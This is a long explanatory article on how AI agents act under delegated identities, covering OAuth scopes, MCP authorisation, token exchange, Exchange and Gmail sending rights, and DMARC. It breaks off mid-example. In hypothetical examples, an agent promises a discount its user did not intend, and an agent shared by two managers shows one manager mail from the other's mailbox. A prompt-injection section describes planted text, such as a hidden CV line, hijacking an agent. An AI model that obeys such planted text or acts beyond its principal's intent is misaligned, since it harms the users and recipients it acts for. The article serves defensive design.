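# Permission models for AI agents that act under delegated or shared identities

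## What it means for a software agent to act with someone else's permissions

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose actions and carries them out through tools, such as searching a mailbox or sending a reply. It usually acts in an account that belongs to somebody else. The mail service accepts the agent's requests because the account's owner has delegated some of her authority to the agent. The person, organisation or program whose authority an action uses is the principal for that action. Programs have used delegated authority for decades, and the vocabulary for it is older than language models. An ordinary mail program sends what its user typed when she presses a button, but an agent decides what to write and when to send it, so permission to send covers many messages that nobody has thought about in advance.

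Suppose a sales manager connects an assistant agent to her work mailbox and tells it to deal with routine customer questions. A customer writes to ask whether his spring discount still applies. The agent searches the mailbox, finds the spring quotation and replies from her address that the discount still applies. The customer now has a promise from the sales manager, who had meant to end that discount in June.

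The mail service worked correctly throughout. It had established whose authority the request carried, which is authentication, and it had checked that this authority extended to sending mail, which is authorisation. The definitions go back at least to 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, described authenticating as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and authorising as granting a principal access to certain information. (Some services record both the manager and the agent, others only the manager, and the difference matters later.)

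The problem was that the agent's actions did not match what she wanted. The mail service had no information about her intent, and the agent had only one sentence about it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the research, traces much of the difficulty to the fact that users typically state a goal and the agent picks the concrete operations as it gathers information. The customer got his answer, but the survey adds that finishing a task does not show that the agent stayed within the authority its user gave it.

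Access control is the part of a system that enforces authorisation. For each request, it decides whether a principal may perform a given operation on a given object. For example, a sales manager may read the messages in her own mailbox but not those in the finance director's. Sending is harder to describe this way because the object could be either the mailbox a message leaves from or its recipient. The permissions described below concern the mailbox.

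### How an OAuth grant works

The crude way to give an agent access to a mailbox is to share the password. Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, lists several problems with this approach: the program has to store the password, it gets far more access than it needs, and the owner can't cut off one program without changing the password for all of them. OAuth 2.0, the standard Hardt edited and much of the web now uses, gives the program its own credential instead.

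1. The agent's maker has registered the program with the mail provider, which knows it by a client identifier. To request access, the program sends the manager's browser to the provider's authorisation server, along with its identifier, the permissions it wants and an address to return to.
2. The authorisation server has her sign in and then shows a consent screen listing those permissions. She types her password into the provider's own page, so the agent never handles it. She may be able to accept some permissions and refuse others: Google's undated guide to OAuth tells developers to compare what the user granted with what the program needs, and to disable any feature that lacks its permission.
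3. If she agrees, the server returns her browser to the program with an authorisation code. The code works once, and Hardt recommends a maximum life of ten minutes. The program exchanges it for an access token, a credential that the mail service accepts as proof of permission, and often for a refresh token as well.
4. The program attaches the access token to each call to the mail service. The service checks that the token is valid and covers the operation, and then carries the operation out.
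5. Access tokens expire. The one in Hardt's example lasts 3,600 seconds, or an hour. The program then presents the refresh token to the authorisation server and receives a new access token. The manager need not be at her desk for this, or awake.
6. When she revokes the grant, the refresh token stops working and the program can obtain no more access tokens.

Revoking an agent's access does not always take effect immediately. The standard allows access tokens that carry their own authorisation data in signed form, and a service that checked only the signature and expiry time would keep accepting such a token until its one-hour lifetime ended. Revocation also cannot recall messages the agent has already sent. If the manager discovers the discount reply on Thursday and disconnects the agent, the customer has still been promised the discount.

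The manager consents only once, at step 2, before the customer has written. Every later message depends on that consent. The delay between consent and action hardly matters for a calendar program that adds the events she clicks on, because each click shows what she wants at that moment. But an agent that works through the night has only the original consent and any instructions that came with it.

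### What a scope can and cannot express

A scope is a label on a token that names the kinds of operation the token permits. In Hardt's standard, a scope is a string of characters, and each authorisation server decides what its own strings mean. In Google's undated list of Gmail scopes, gmail.readonly allows a program to "View your email messages and settings", and gmail.send allows it to "Send email on your behalf". The sales manager's agent can do its work with those two scopes.

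Google puts the reading scope in "restricted", its most closely vetted class, because it gives wide access to user data. It puts the sending scope one class lower. That ranking makes sense if the danger is a leak, but a manager who worries about what an agent might promise in her name would probably reverse it.

Neither string can include a customer's name, so she can allow or refuse sending in general, but she cannot allow only a particular reply to a particular customer. Some Gmail scopes do restrict when a program can act. For example, an add-on that runs inside Gmail can request permission that lets it send mail only when the user interacts with it. This is somewhat useful because it requires her presence, but it does not restrict the recipient or the wording.

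Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, describe the gap in terms of operators and operands. The operator is the tool, such as a bank's transfer function, and the operands are the values it works on, such as $100 and Bob. OAuth scopes govern the operator. In the manager's case, the operator is "send" and the operands are an address and the text of a reply. The researchers simulated calls that kept a permitted operator but changed the amount or the recipient, and every call passed a scope-based check. A check that ignores operands cannot reject a wrong one, so this result follows from the design and does not measure how often a real agent would make such a call. It does show that choosing the right scope would not have stopped any of the simulated calls.

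A provider could make scopes somewhat finer. A mail service could offer permission to reply only to people already in a conversation, for example, though Google's list of Gmail scopes has no such option. Sharma and colleagues argue that this refinement soon reaches a limit, because the possible combinations of operands multiply and because some values, such as a quarter of today's bank balance, exist only once the task is under way. For email, the argument looks right about the text of a message but weaker about its recipients, whom the user often knows beforehand. Sharma and colleagues propose deriving the limits from the task itself instead of refining scopes.

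### Least privilege

The oldest advice on how much authority to lend is the rule of least privilege, under which a program should hold only the authority its task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder stated it for every program and every user of a system. The rule limits the damage when a program malfunctions or falls under someone else's control, because the program can misuse only the authority it has. Google applies the same rule to Gmail in its advice to choose the most narrowly focused scope possible.

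The sales manager's agent satisfies the rule, at least as far as scopes can express it. It needs to read and send mail, and it has permission to do both but cannot, for example, delete her mail. However, the permission to send mail also lets it send any content to any recipient.

Zhou and Zhang point out that the rule also depends on someone knowing what the task needs, but an agent chooses its plan as it works. To answer the question about the discount, it might read one conversation or search five years of correspondence. If the customer wrote in Portuguese, it might translate the message itself or send it to a hosted translation service, which would disclose the message to another company. Zhou and Zhang note that permission to read a document need not include permission to transmit it. The two ways of translating therefore need different permissions, but the manager sees the consent screen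 before the agent has made either plan. It is easiest to grant enough permission for any plan the agent might adopt.

### Tools and tool servers

A language model produces text. To send an email, the model writes the name of a tool and its arguments, and a program around the model recognises this as a tool call and carries it out. The tool may be a function inside the same program, or it may belong to a tool server, a separate program that offers tools to any agent able to connect to it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for that connection.

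The permissions chapter of the standard, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), applies OAuth to tool servers. WorkOS (2026), an identity vendor, described the revision of 28 July as still current in September 2026. In this revision, the tool server has the role that the mail service had in the steps above and receives requests that carry access tokens. The agent's program must attach a token to every HTTP request. The tool server must verify that the token was meant for that server, and it must not accept or pass on any other token. A tool server that connects an agent to a separate mail service therefore needs a second credential for the mail service, which never deals with the agent directly.

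However, the specification makes authorisation optional for implementers, and it excludes one common arrangement from the OAuth procedure, in which the tool server runs on the user's own machine and exchanges text with the agent through standard input and output. Such a server should take its credentials from the environment. In practice that means whatever key or password somebody has stored on the machine for it, and the manager may never see a consent screen.

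The specification also covers an agent that discovers partway through a task that its token does not permit the next operation. The tool server should refuse the call and name the scopes it requires. A program acting for a user should then request a new token covering those scopes and the ones it had requested before. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, presents this as a response to tasks that run for a long time, span several systems and need more privileges as new information arrives. It also partly addresses Zhou and Zhang's difficulty, because an agent can start with little authority and ask for more when needed. However, the set of scopes tends to grow, because each new request repeats the earlier scopes, including any the agent needed only briefly.

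Composio's *The MCP 2026-07-28 Update*, a vendor's guide to the July revision, includes a sample tool call. The call contains the protocol version, the tool's name ("search"), an argument ("otters"), and the name and version of the calling program. It has no field for the user's request or for the text in the model's context when it produced the call.

The checks that follow don't establish why the agent made the call either. In the Agentic AI Foundation's account, the authorisation server establishes who the caller is and what the user granted, and the tool server establishes whether the token is valid there and whether policy allows the call. The agent might confirm the discount because the manager told it to, because it misread an old quotation, or because a line in the customer's message led it to agree. The tool server receives the same call with the same valid token in every case.

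Sharma and colleagues go further, and slightly too far, in saying that a server can't distinguish between any two actions taken with a token if the scope permits both. The server can inspect a message's recipient and text, and its own policy could refuse the hundredth message in an hour or any message to an address outside the company, but it can't inspect the reason for sending a message.

### Prompt injection

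An agent can take instructions from the wrong person. This can happen through prompt injection, in which an agent wrongly treats text in the material it reads as an instruction. The Record gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening system to approve it for interview. The system is supposed to assess that line as part of the CV, but it may obey it instead.

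The fault arises because the manager's instruction and the customer's message both reach the language model as text, and the model has no dependable way to tell them apart. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in December 2025, contrasts this with an older attack on databases. A programmer can stop SQL injection by telling the database which part of a request is the command and which part is data. Developers can train a model to prioritise its instructions, or mark the data for it, but the NCSC regards such measures as laying a distinction over a technology that "inherently does not distinguish between the two". ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the centre's view that these attacks "may never be totally mitigated", though defences could still make successful attacks rare.

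An agent that works in email is especially exposed because anyone who has the address can put text in the inbox, whereas a shared folder usually takes files only from colleagues. The sales manager prints her address on her business cards, and much of her job is hearing from people she has never met, so she can hardly limit the agent to senders she knows. When the agent opens a message from a stranger, it passes that person's text to a model that can use her permission to send email.

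The stranger needs no password or token because the access check only tests whether the manager has authority and the operation is permitted, and both are true. Security researchers call a program in the agent's position a confused deputy, meaning a program with legitimate authority that is led to use it for someone who lacks that authority. The NCSC calls language models "inherently confusable". According to Security Boulevard's *Prompt Injection Can’t Be Fully Mitigated, NCSC Says Reduce Impact Instead* (2025), the practical advice is to assume that some injections will succeed and to limit their effects with controls outside the model. The token's scopes are one such control. If the agent has permission only to read, a message that takes it over cannot make it send mail through the manager's account.

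## Delegation, impersonation and shared accounts

When the sales manager finds the discount reply among her sent messages, she may not know whether she, the agent, or a colleague who knows her password wrote it. The mail service's log records whatever identity came with the request, so whether she can tell from the log depends on which of four common methods the agent used to access the mailbox.

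### Four arrangements and their log entries

The agent can use the manager's own session. She signs in to webmail, and the agent then operates her browser, reading the screen and clicking "Send". The mail service receives requests from her session and records only her name. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, an identity standards body, points out that such agents bypass the authorisation controls on a service's programming interface, and that their actions are nearly impossible to distinguish from the user's. No consent screen has limited the agent to certain scopes, so it can do anything she can do in webmail, such as deleting messages or changing her settings. Under a proposal called Web Bot Auth, agents would sign their web requests, which would let the mail service recognise the company running the agent but not establish what the manager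 had authorised.

The agent can hold a token that names both the manager and the agent, so the log can record that the agent sent the reply under her authority. This is delegation in the strict sense. The OAuth grant described earlier comes close, because the provider knows the program's client identifier. But a service might not copy the identifier into its log, and South reports that services often record an agent's call exactly as if the user had made it.

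The agent can have its own account and mailbox, such as sales-assistant@example.com. It signs in with its own credentials, and no user needs to be present. The log shows that the agent sent a message, but the company can tell which manager asked for it only if it records that somewhere else.

Several people and agents can also share one account or key. The log then records the shared account, no matter who used it. A static API key, for example, is a fixed string that a program presents with each request. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft by engineers from companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta, calls such keys an "antipattern" for agents, partly because they "do not convey identity".

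| Arrangement | Who the log can name for the discount reply | How to cut off only the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed session | The manager | Not possible at the mail service; ending the session signs her out too |
| Token naming both | The manager and the agent | Revoke the agent's grant |
| Agent's own account | The agent | Disable that account |
| Shared account or key | The shared account | Change the credential for everyone |

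Shared credentials seem to be common. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a review of standards and products, reports that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys and that only 21.9% treat agents as independent identities. Both figures come from another publication and are best treated as rough.

### How token exchange records a delegation

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines the standard way to put two names in one token. It lets a program trade one token for another, for instance when a service has received a user's token and needs to call a second service on her behalf.

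1. The program sends the authorisation server a subject token, which represents the person it is acting for. It may add an actor token, which represents the party that will do the acting. It can also name the service it wants to call and the scopes it wants.
2. The server validates the tokens and applies its own policy. The subject token may include a "may_act" entry, which identifies a party allowed to act for that person, and the server can check the program against it.
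3. If the server agrees, it issues a new token, which can be much narrower than the old one. In one of the standard's examples, the new token works at a single service and lasts one minute.

The new token often takes the form of a JSON Web Token, a list of named entries, called claims, that the issuer typically signs. Decoded, the token for the sales manager's agent might look like this:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
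  "aud": "https://mail.example.com",
  "exp": 1791385200,
  "scope": "mail.read mail.send",
  "sub": "manager@example.com",
  "act": { "sub": "assistant-agent" }
}
```

The first three claims give the issuer, the service that should accept the token, and the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970. The "sub" claim identifies the subject, whose authority the token carries. The "act" claim identifies the actor, the party using that authority. A mail service that receives this token can log both names and apply a rule to the pair, such as refusing to let this agent send mail on this manager's behalf at weekends.

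Without the "act" line, this would be an impersonation token, and nothing in it would show the mail service that an agent was involved. Jones and colleagues describe a program that impersonates someone as "indistinguishable from" that person within the rights the token covers. In their example of impersonation, the program sends a subject token but no actor token, which they note makes delegation impossible. Sending both tokens does not guarantee delegation either, because the authorisation server controls whether the issued token carries two names. The server may have a record of the impersonation, so an investigator could perhaps trace the discount reply there, but not through the mail service's log.

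Impersonation need not carry more authority than delegation. Jones and colleagues allow an impersonation token to be narrow in scope, short-lived or limited to a single use. An impersonation token that allows one reply within the next minute could do less damage than a delegation token that allows sending messages for a year. The two types differ in what the service can record and check.

### Which agent the token names

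South's main recommendation here is that agents stop impersonating users and switch to "on-behalf-of" flows, which produce a token with separate identifiers for the user and the agent. The agent's identifier could go in the "act" claim or in a claim that identifies the client. Kasselman and colleagues put the agent in "client_id" and the user in "sub". An advantage of this approach is that many access tokens already contain "client_id".

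McGuinness (2026) argues in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that a client identifier may not identify a single agent, because it names a client registration that several agents may share. Suppose a sales manager uses one vendor's product to run an agent that answers customers and another that books her travel. If the vendor has registered the product once, both agents act under the same client identifier, and a log that relies on that identifier can't show which agent promised a customer a discount. McGuinness would therefore distinguish the client registration, the person whose authority the request uses, and the actor using that authority. He would also require each actor entry to state who assigned the actor's name, since two companies could each have an "assistant-agent".

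The client identifier is good enough for a company that runs one agent under one registration. McGuinness's objection is stronger for large products and for requests from one company to another, where the receiving service has little information about what a registration covers.

Even an actor claim does not specify what its name refers to. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish the trained model, the configured agent with its instructions and tools, and the running copy of the program, of which there may be thousands at once. If the vendor replaced the model on Wednesday, the name "assistant-agent" could refer to something that behaves differently from the day before. South suggests adding the agent's model, provider and version to its identity, which would at least let the company see the change. South acknowledges that this reduces privacy, because the identifiers that make an audit possible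 also let services track a user's agents from one site to the next.

### Standards and products in 2026

Token exchange is a published standard, but most of the documents that apply it to AI agents are Internet-Drafts, which are working papers of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). Anyone may submit a draft, and it is valid for at most six months unless renewed.

The IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, a 2025 draft by Dissanayaka and Senarath, came closest to South's recommendation but expired on 26 February 2026. It would have added a "requested_actor" field to the consent request, so that the manager would consent to a specific agent. The agent would then have had to authenticate itself when it exchanged the authorisation code for an access token.

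The proposal by Kasselman and colleagues has gone further. An IETF working group on the identity of programs adopted it, and by 9 September 2026 a working-group draft, draft-ietf-wimse-aims, had replaced it, according to the IETF's status page. Adoption means that the group has agreed to work on the document, which is still some way from becoming a standard. In April, Otsuka and colleagues had criticized an earlier version for leaving its security sections unwritten. The July version fills them mainly by referring readers to the security advice in the standards it combines. This is defensible because the draft introduces no new protocol, but combining sound standards can create problems that none of them has alone.

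McGuinness's draft dates from April 2026 and was due to expire on 1 November. It would standardise how tokens describe an actor, but it leaves each organisation to decide which actors may act for whom.

The US National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, part of the standards agency NIST, has also begun work on agent identity. As of April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues knew of only a concept paper from the centre, which sets out five areas of focus but gives no guidance on implementation.

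In October 2025, South listed Microsoft Entra Agent ID and a product from Okta among systems that vendors were developing or rolling out to give agents their own managed identities. These systems are meant to let administrators discover, approve and audit agents much as they do employees. South worried that each vendor would build its own scheme, leaving an agent that works across several companies with dozens of identities.

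### An agent engages a second agent

Suppose a customer writes in Portuguese and the assistant passes the job to a translation agent, which needs to read the earlier conversation in the manager's mailbox. Token exchange can express this by placing one "act" claim inside another:

```
{
  "sub": "manager@example.com",
  "act": {
    "sub": "translation-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "assistant-agent" }
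  }
}
```

The outermost actor, the translation agent, is making the current request. The assistant came before it, and in a longer chain the earliest actor would be nested deepest. The manager is still the subject, so a reader of the log can trace the translation agent's request to her authority, even though she has never heard of that agent.

Jones and colleagues treat the earlier actors as information only, so the mail service must base its decision only on the token's top-level claims and the current actor. A company therefore can't use the chain to enforce a rule that the translation agent may read the mailbox only when the assistant has engaged it. The history is also only as reliable as the servers that passed it along. McGuinness warns that a server doesn't authenticate earlier actors by reissuing a token that includes them. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain Delegation for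 OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens*, propose a cryptographically verifiable record of each step, which would address this reliability problem.

Authority should also narrow at each step of a delegation chain. The translation agent should be able to read only one conversation and send nothing. South describes two ways to pass on less authority. With token exchange, the assistant asks the authorisation server for a weaker token, which keeps policy in one place but adds a delay to each request. With formats such as Macaroons, the assistant can produce a weaker token without contacting the server, but there is no clear way to cancel the tokens it has passed on. Neither method can restrict the translation agent to one conversation if the mail service's scopes are no finer than Gmail's.

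A company could also limit the length of the chain. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) includes this among six types of delegation it defines for agents. A limit of zero stops the assistant from delegating at all, and a limit of one lets it engage the translation agent but stops that agent from engaging anyone else. This control is crude, but an administrator can set it without predicting which agents the assistant will use.

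### Two managers share an assistant

Suppose the sales manager and the service manager share one assistant. Each has granted it access to her own mailbox, so it holds two tokens. The service manager asks what discount a customer was offered in the spring, and the assistant finds the answer in the sales manager's mail. The log correctly records the sales manager as subject and the assistant as actor, but it omits the service manager, who made the request and has no right to read that mailbox. The assistant has become a confused deputy even though nobody attacked it.

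In a similar example from South, a finance chief's agent answers questions in a chat channel and may disclose salaries because it can read everything the finance chief can. OAuth dealt with one user's permissions at a time, and as of October 2025 South knew of no widely used protocol for agents that serve a group. The natural remedy is to limit the agent to what everyone in the channel may read.

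That remedy suits a chat channel but works badly for email. The two managers may have few messages in common, so an assistant restricted to those would be of little use to either of them. A customer has no permission to read any company mailbox, but answering his question means telling him something from one. Somebody has to decide what may leave the company in replies to customers, because comparing permissions will not settle that. Separate sessions would help with the two managers. The assistant would use only the token of the manager who asked, and would keep what it read for one manager out of its answers to the other.

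### An employee leaves

If the sales manager leaves the company, an administrator closes her account. Her agent's authority came from her, so it should end the same day, but it may not. Jones and colleagues say that a token exchange creates no tight link between the old token and the new one, and that passing on a revocation is up to each implementation. The translation agent's token could therefore still work after the company had revoked the token it was derived from. This delay matters most when somebody has stolen a credential.

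An agent with its own account has the opposite problem, because the account is meant to stay active after the person instructing the agent leaves. This is useful when a task takes weeks. In South's example, an agent setting up a new employee's equipment, accounts and benefits should not stop halfway because the person who started it has left. But an AI sales assistant could also keep answering customers under a former employee's instructions, and nobody may have taken responsibility for it.

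South distinguishes revoking an agent's credentials from removing its identity. If the credentials are only revoked, the agent may remain registered and on access lists, so it could regain access if somebody issued it a new credential. For removal, South points to SCIM, a standard that companies use to create and delete employees' accounts across many systems, and to an experimental extension that would give each agent an entry with a named owner. The owner field seems the most useful part, because when the manager's entry disappears, the company can search for agents that list her as owner and reassign or delete them.

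Ibrahim and Li would tie the agent's authority more directly to the manager's. Their system stores users, agents and resources as a graph, and it permits an action only if a chain of delegation leads back to a user who currently has access to the resource. When the company removes the manager's access, the chain breaks and the agent's next request fails without a separate revocation. This works only where every service checks the live graph, and Ibrahim and Li assume one central domain of trust. An outside service that accepts the agent's token without checking the graph could still accept it after the manager had left.

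### A message nobody recalls approving

A customer receives an email from a company's support mailbox promising a refund. Five employees and an agent use the mailbox through one shared account, and none of the employees remembers approving the message. The log records only the account and the time, so it cannot show whether an employee approved the message and forgot or the agent sent it unprompted.

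Kasselman and colleagues say that a record should contain at least the authenticated agent, any user it acted for, the resource, the action, the decision, the time, and an identifier that links related requests. If the company kept such records for the agent and had employees sign in individually, it could establish whether the agent sent the refund message and under whose authority. The mailbox could stay shared if each user had a separate credential for it.

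The record might still not explain the approval. If the agent's own window displayed "Send this reply?" and somebody clicked "Yes", the mail service would have received only the request that followed. Kasselman and colleagues say that such a click is not authorisation by itself. They want the agent to turn it into an event at the authorisation server, for example by having the server notify the employee on her phone and wait for her answer. The server would then record who approved the request and when. They concede in the draft that the existing protocol for such notifications is poorly suited to approvals needed in the middle of a task, which is when an email agent would usually need them.

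### Whether agents should have their own identity

Ibrahim and Li hold that an agent should never impersonate a user, and should instead have its own identity and act only under a user's delegation. There are strong practical reasons for this. Suppose an agent sends email for a manager. If the log records which messages the agent sent, she can check them all for promises she didn't want made. She can also shut the agent off and keep using her mailbox, which she couldn't do if the agent had been reusing her login session.

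South goes somewhat further, claiming that records of this kind make it possible to trace every action to its origin. That is too hopeful for an email agent. If a stranger's message led the agent to confirm the discount, tracing the confirmation to the stranger would require a record of what the agent read before it replied. Kasselman and colleagues ask for records that would let an operator reconstruct a whole task, but a token with two names does not provide them.

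The main objection to separate identities is that giving an agent its own identity does not reduce its authority. In full delegation, one of Ibrahim and Li's six types, an agent acts for a user without constraints, which they equate with classical impersonation. Such an agent could have its own identity and still send anything to anyone. In their system, the agent's limits come from the extent of the delegation and the set of resources it may currently work on. McGuinness likewise leaves what a named actor may do to local policy.

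This reply is correct, but it omits that separate identities make separate permissions possible. A mail service that can't tell the agent from the manager has to give them the same permissions, because any rule restricting the agent would also restrict her. Once the service can tell them apart, the company can let the manager email anyone and limit the agent to existing customers. Someone still has to write that rule, and issuing agent identities without it improves the company's records but leaves its risk about the same.

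A separate account can also leave the agent unable to do its job, because its mailbox starts empty. This may not matter for an agent that only arranges meetings, since people can copy it on the messages it needs. But to answer the customer about his discount, the agent needs the manager's old correspondence, including the spring quotation. She can forward the relevant messages each time, but that is much of the work she wanted to hand over. If she instead gives the agent's account standing access to her mailbox, it can again read everything in it.

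## The right to send as a person or as a domain

Even when an agent has its own account, someone must still decide whose address customers see on its messages. "Sending as someone" covers both the right to submit a message through a person's mailbox, which that person's mail service grants or refuses, and the right to have outside mail systems accept a message as coming from a domain, such as example.com. The customer's mail system can check only the domain, because it has no record of who works for the company or who may write for whom.

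An email has one field for its author, called From, and another, called Sender, for cases in which somebody else transmitted the message. A secretary who sends a letter for her employer is the traditional case. For the sales manager's agent, the two fields might look like this:

```
From: Sales Manager <manager@example.com>
Sender: Sales Assistant <sales-assistant@example.com>
```

Outlook would typically show the customer "Sales Assistant on behalf of Sales Manager". Without the Sender line, the customer would see only the manager's name. A sending program can write anything in the From and Sender fields, so neither is very reliable unless a mail service checks it.

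### Sending through a mailbox in Exchange

Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted mail service, separates reading from sending. *Manage permissions for recipients in Exchange Online*, an undated Microsoft help page for administrators, describes three permissions that one account can hold on another account's mailbox. Full Access lets a delegate open the mailbox and add or remove messages, but not send from it. The other two, Send As and Send on Behalf, let a delegate send messages but not read the mailbox. Messages sent with Send As appear to come directly from the mailbox's owner. Messages sent with Send on Behalf show both names, and replies go to the owner.

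If an account has both Send As and Send on Behalf permissions, Exchange always uses Send As, so a company that wants customers to see the agent's name has to make sure the agent doesn't also have Send As.

The manager can grant Send on Behalf herself in Outlook, but only an administrator can grant Send As, according to Microsoft's *Send Outlook messages from another user*, an undated developer guide. The division is sensible, because the permission that hides the delegate from customers needs a second person's agreement. But an OAuth grant can get around it. Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs use Exchange, has a permission called Mail.Send. If the manager signs in and consents to it, the agent sends as her and the customer sees no other name. In a company that lets employees approve programs for themselves, she has given the agent much the same power as Send As without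 asking an administrator. (Mail.Send also exists in a form that needs no signed-in user and reaches every mailbox, which is a matter for the discussion of domain-wide grants.)

To send from a mailbox other than the signed-in user's, the program needs a second permission, Mail.Send.Shared, and the user must hold Send As or Send on Behalf for that mailbox. The program fills in the From address, and Graph sets the Sender to match the user's permission. In one of Microsoft's examples, a user with neither Send As nor Send on Behalf tries to send from a colleague's address, and the request fails with the error "ErrorSendAsDenied".

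With Mail.Send.Shared, the agent can use any sending rights the manager has. If she still has Send As on the orders mailbox from covering for a colleague two years ago, her consent covers that mailbox too. According to the reference page *Mail.Send.Shared*, the delegated form of the permission needs no administrator's approval by default. Microsoft notes that a program cannot currently use Graph to find out which mailboxes the user has permissions for, so the agent's maker can't use it to show her a list before she consents.

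### Sending through a mailbox in Gmail

Gmail's mailbox delegation bundles permissions that Exchange grants separately. Google's *Delegate & collaborate on email*, an undated help page, says that delegates can read, send and delete messages but cannot change the account's password. An agent that only needs to send mail for the manager could therefore also delete her mail.

A delegate must be a user in the same organisation, so an agent would need a user account there. An administrator decides whether employees may delegate, and each employee then chooses her delegates. Google's *Let users delegate access to a Gmail account*, also undated, describes two settings. Recipients see either the addresses of both the owner and the delegate, or only the owner's. Google's *New controls for displaying sender attribution for shared mailboxes* (2020) gives showing both as the default. Showing only the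 owner's address has roughly the same effect as Send As, and an administrator can let employees choose that setting for themselves.

Switching delegation off for the whole organisation suspends existing delegations but does not delete them. Google warns that they all become active again as soon as an administrator switches the feature back on. An administrator who switches delegation off in response to an incident should therefore also remove the agent as a delegate. Otherwise, the agent could regain access months later when somebody restores the setting for another reason.

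A send-as alias is a separate feature for someone who owns a second address. According to Google's undated help page *Send emails from a different address or alias*, Gmail sends a confirmation message to that address and lets the user send from it once she has opened the link. Opening the link proves that she could read mail there on that day. Recipients may still see her original Gmail address with the words "on behalf of", because Gmail includes an address that its own servers can authenticate.

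An agent with an ordinary user token can't create aliases or delegates through Gmail's API. Google's *Gmail API . users . settings . sendAs* reserves alias creation for service accounts with authority over the whole domain, and Google's *Manage delegates* requires the same authority to manage delegates. This limit prevents an agent hijacked by a stranger's message from using its token to make the stranger a delegate of the manager's mailbox.

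The gmail.send scope needs only the manager's consent. Messages sent with it come from her address. The setting that displays a delegate's name has no effect because Gmail treats the agent as a program she has authorised, not as a delegate.

| Right | Who grants it | What From and Sender show | Where the sent copy goes | How to end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange Send As | Administrator | The manager in both | The agent's Sent Items by default | Administrator removes the permission |
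| Exchange Send on Behalf | Manager or administrator | Manager in From, agent in Sender | The agent's Sent Items by default | Manager or administrator removes the permission |
| Graph Mail.Send with the manager signed in | Manager, or an administrator where company policy requires it | The manager in both | The manager's Sent Items, unless the program declines a copy | Revoke the program's grant |
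| Gmail delegation | Manager, if the administrator allows it | Both addresses by default, or only the manager's | The manager's Sent folder | Manager removes the delegate |
| Gmail send-as alias | User, after confirming the address | Alias in From; the original address may also appear | The Gmail account that sent it | Delete the alias |
| Gmail's gmail.send scope | Manager, or an administrator where company policy requires it | The manager in From | The manager's Sent folder | Revoke the program's grant |

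### Whether a sent copy exists

The sales manager found the discount promise in her Sent Items folder, but if a different program had sent it, she might have found nothing there. A program that sends mail through Graph can set the saveToSentItems option to false so that Exchange keeps no copy in that folder. Microsoft's first sample request for sending mail uses this setting. A developer who copies the sample, perhaps without noticing that line, will build an agent whose messages don't appear in Sent Items.

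If the agent signs in with its own account and sends for the manager as a delegate, the copy goes to the agent's folder by default. An administrator can make the manager's mailbox always keep a copy of what delegates send from it, and Microsoft says this setting overrides the program's choice. The setting does not cover an agent that uses the manager's own token, because Exchange does not treat that agent as a delegate. This is a practical reason to prefer a separate account for the agent.

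Even then, where the copy is saved can depend on how the agent opened the mailbox. The blog post *No copy of the sent item is preserved* describes a mailbox with such a setting switched on. Messages sent in the standard way were saved in both the delegate's and the owner's mailboxes, but messages the delegate sent after opening the owner's mailbox directly were saved only in the owner's. A reviewer who checked only the agent's Sent Items would have missed the second group.

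### How other mail systems check a domain

The customer's mail system cannot look up these mailbox permissions when it receives the agent's reply. It relies instead on records that the company publishes in the Domain Name System (DNS), the public directory of internet domains. Three mechanisms use these records: the Sender Policy Framework (SPF), DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), and DMARC, which combines the results of the other two. *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026) sets out the current rules for DMARC. The Internet Engineering Task Force published these rules on 20 May 2026 and moved the protocol onto its standards track (*IETF publishes updated DMARC specification*, 2026).

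1. For SPF, the company publishes a list of the servers that may send mail for a domain. A server that delivers a message supplies a return address for bounces, which recipients rarely see. The receiving system looks up the list for that address's domain and checks whether the delivering server is on it.
2. For DKIM, the sending system signs the message with a private key and adds the signature as a header, which includes the signing domain. The receiving system fetches the matching public key from that domain's DNS records and verifies the signature.
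3. For DMARC, the receiving system takes the domain in the From field and looks for the company's DMARC record. It then compares the From domain with the domains that passed SPF or DKIM. At least one of them must match it, a condition called alignment. Under strict alignment the two domains must be identical. Under relaxed alignment, the default, they need only belong to the same organisation's domain, so mail.example.com matches example.com.
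4. If neither check produces a match, the message fails DMARC. The company's record states what it would like to happen next: "none" expresses no preference, "quarantine" marks the message as suspicious, and "reject" treats the use of the domain as invalid. The receiving system may follow this request or make its own decision.

The third step, DMARC, is necessary because a message with a false From address can pass the first two, SPF and DKIM. A fraudster can publish an SPF list and a DKIM key for his own domain, and his mail will pass both checks for that domain. DMARC checks that a domain that passed matches the one in the From address the customer sees.

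Herr and Levine limit DMARC to the From field, so it does not verify the Sender field, where the customer would learn about an agent. They also exclude the display name, the free text beside the From address. A stranger can therefore write "Sales Manager" beside an address at a domain he owns and pass DMARC for that domain.

### What a sending service's key allows

Companies often send notifications, newsletters and automated replies through a mail-sending service instead of employees' mailboxes. An agent may use such a service because a program needs only an API key to send through it. If the service signed the messages only for its own domain, the signature would not align with the company's From address. Herr and Levine explain that a company has no generally accepted way to publish a list of outside domains that may sign for it. To solve this, the service commonly holds a private key,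 and the company publishes the matching public key under its own domain.

A message an agent sends this way might reach the customer with the headers below. The customer's mail system adds the Authentication-Results lines.

```
Return-Path: <b-4471@bounces.mailservice.example>
Authentication-Results: mx.customer.example;
    spf=pass smtp.mailfrom=bounces.mailservice.example;
    dkim=pass header.d=example.com;
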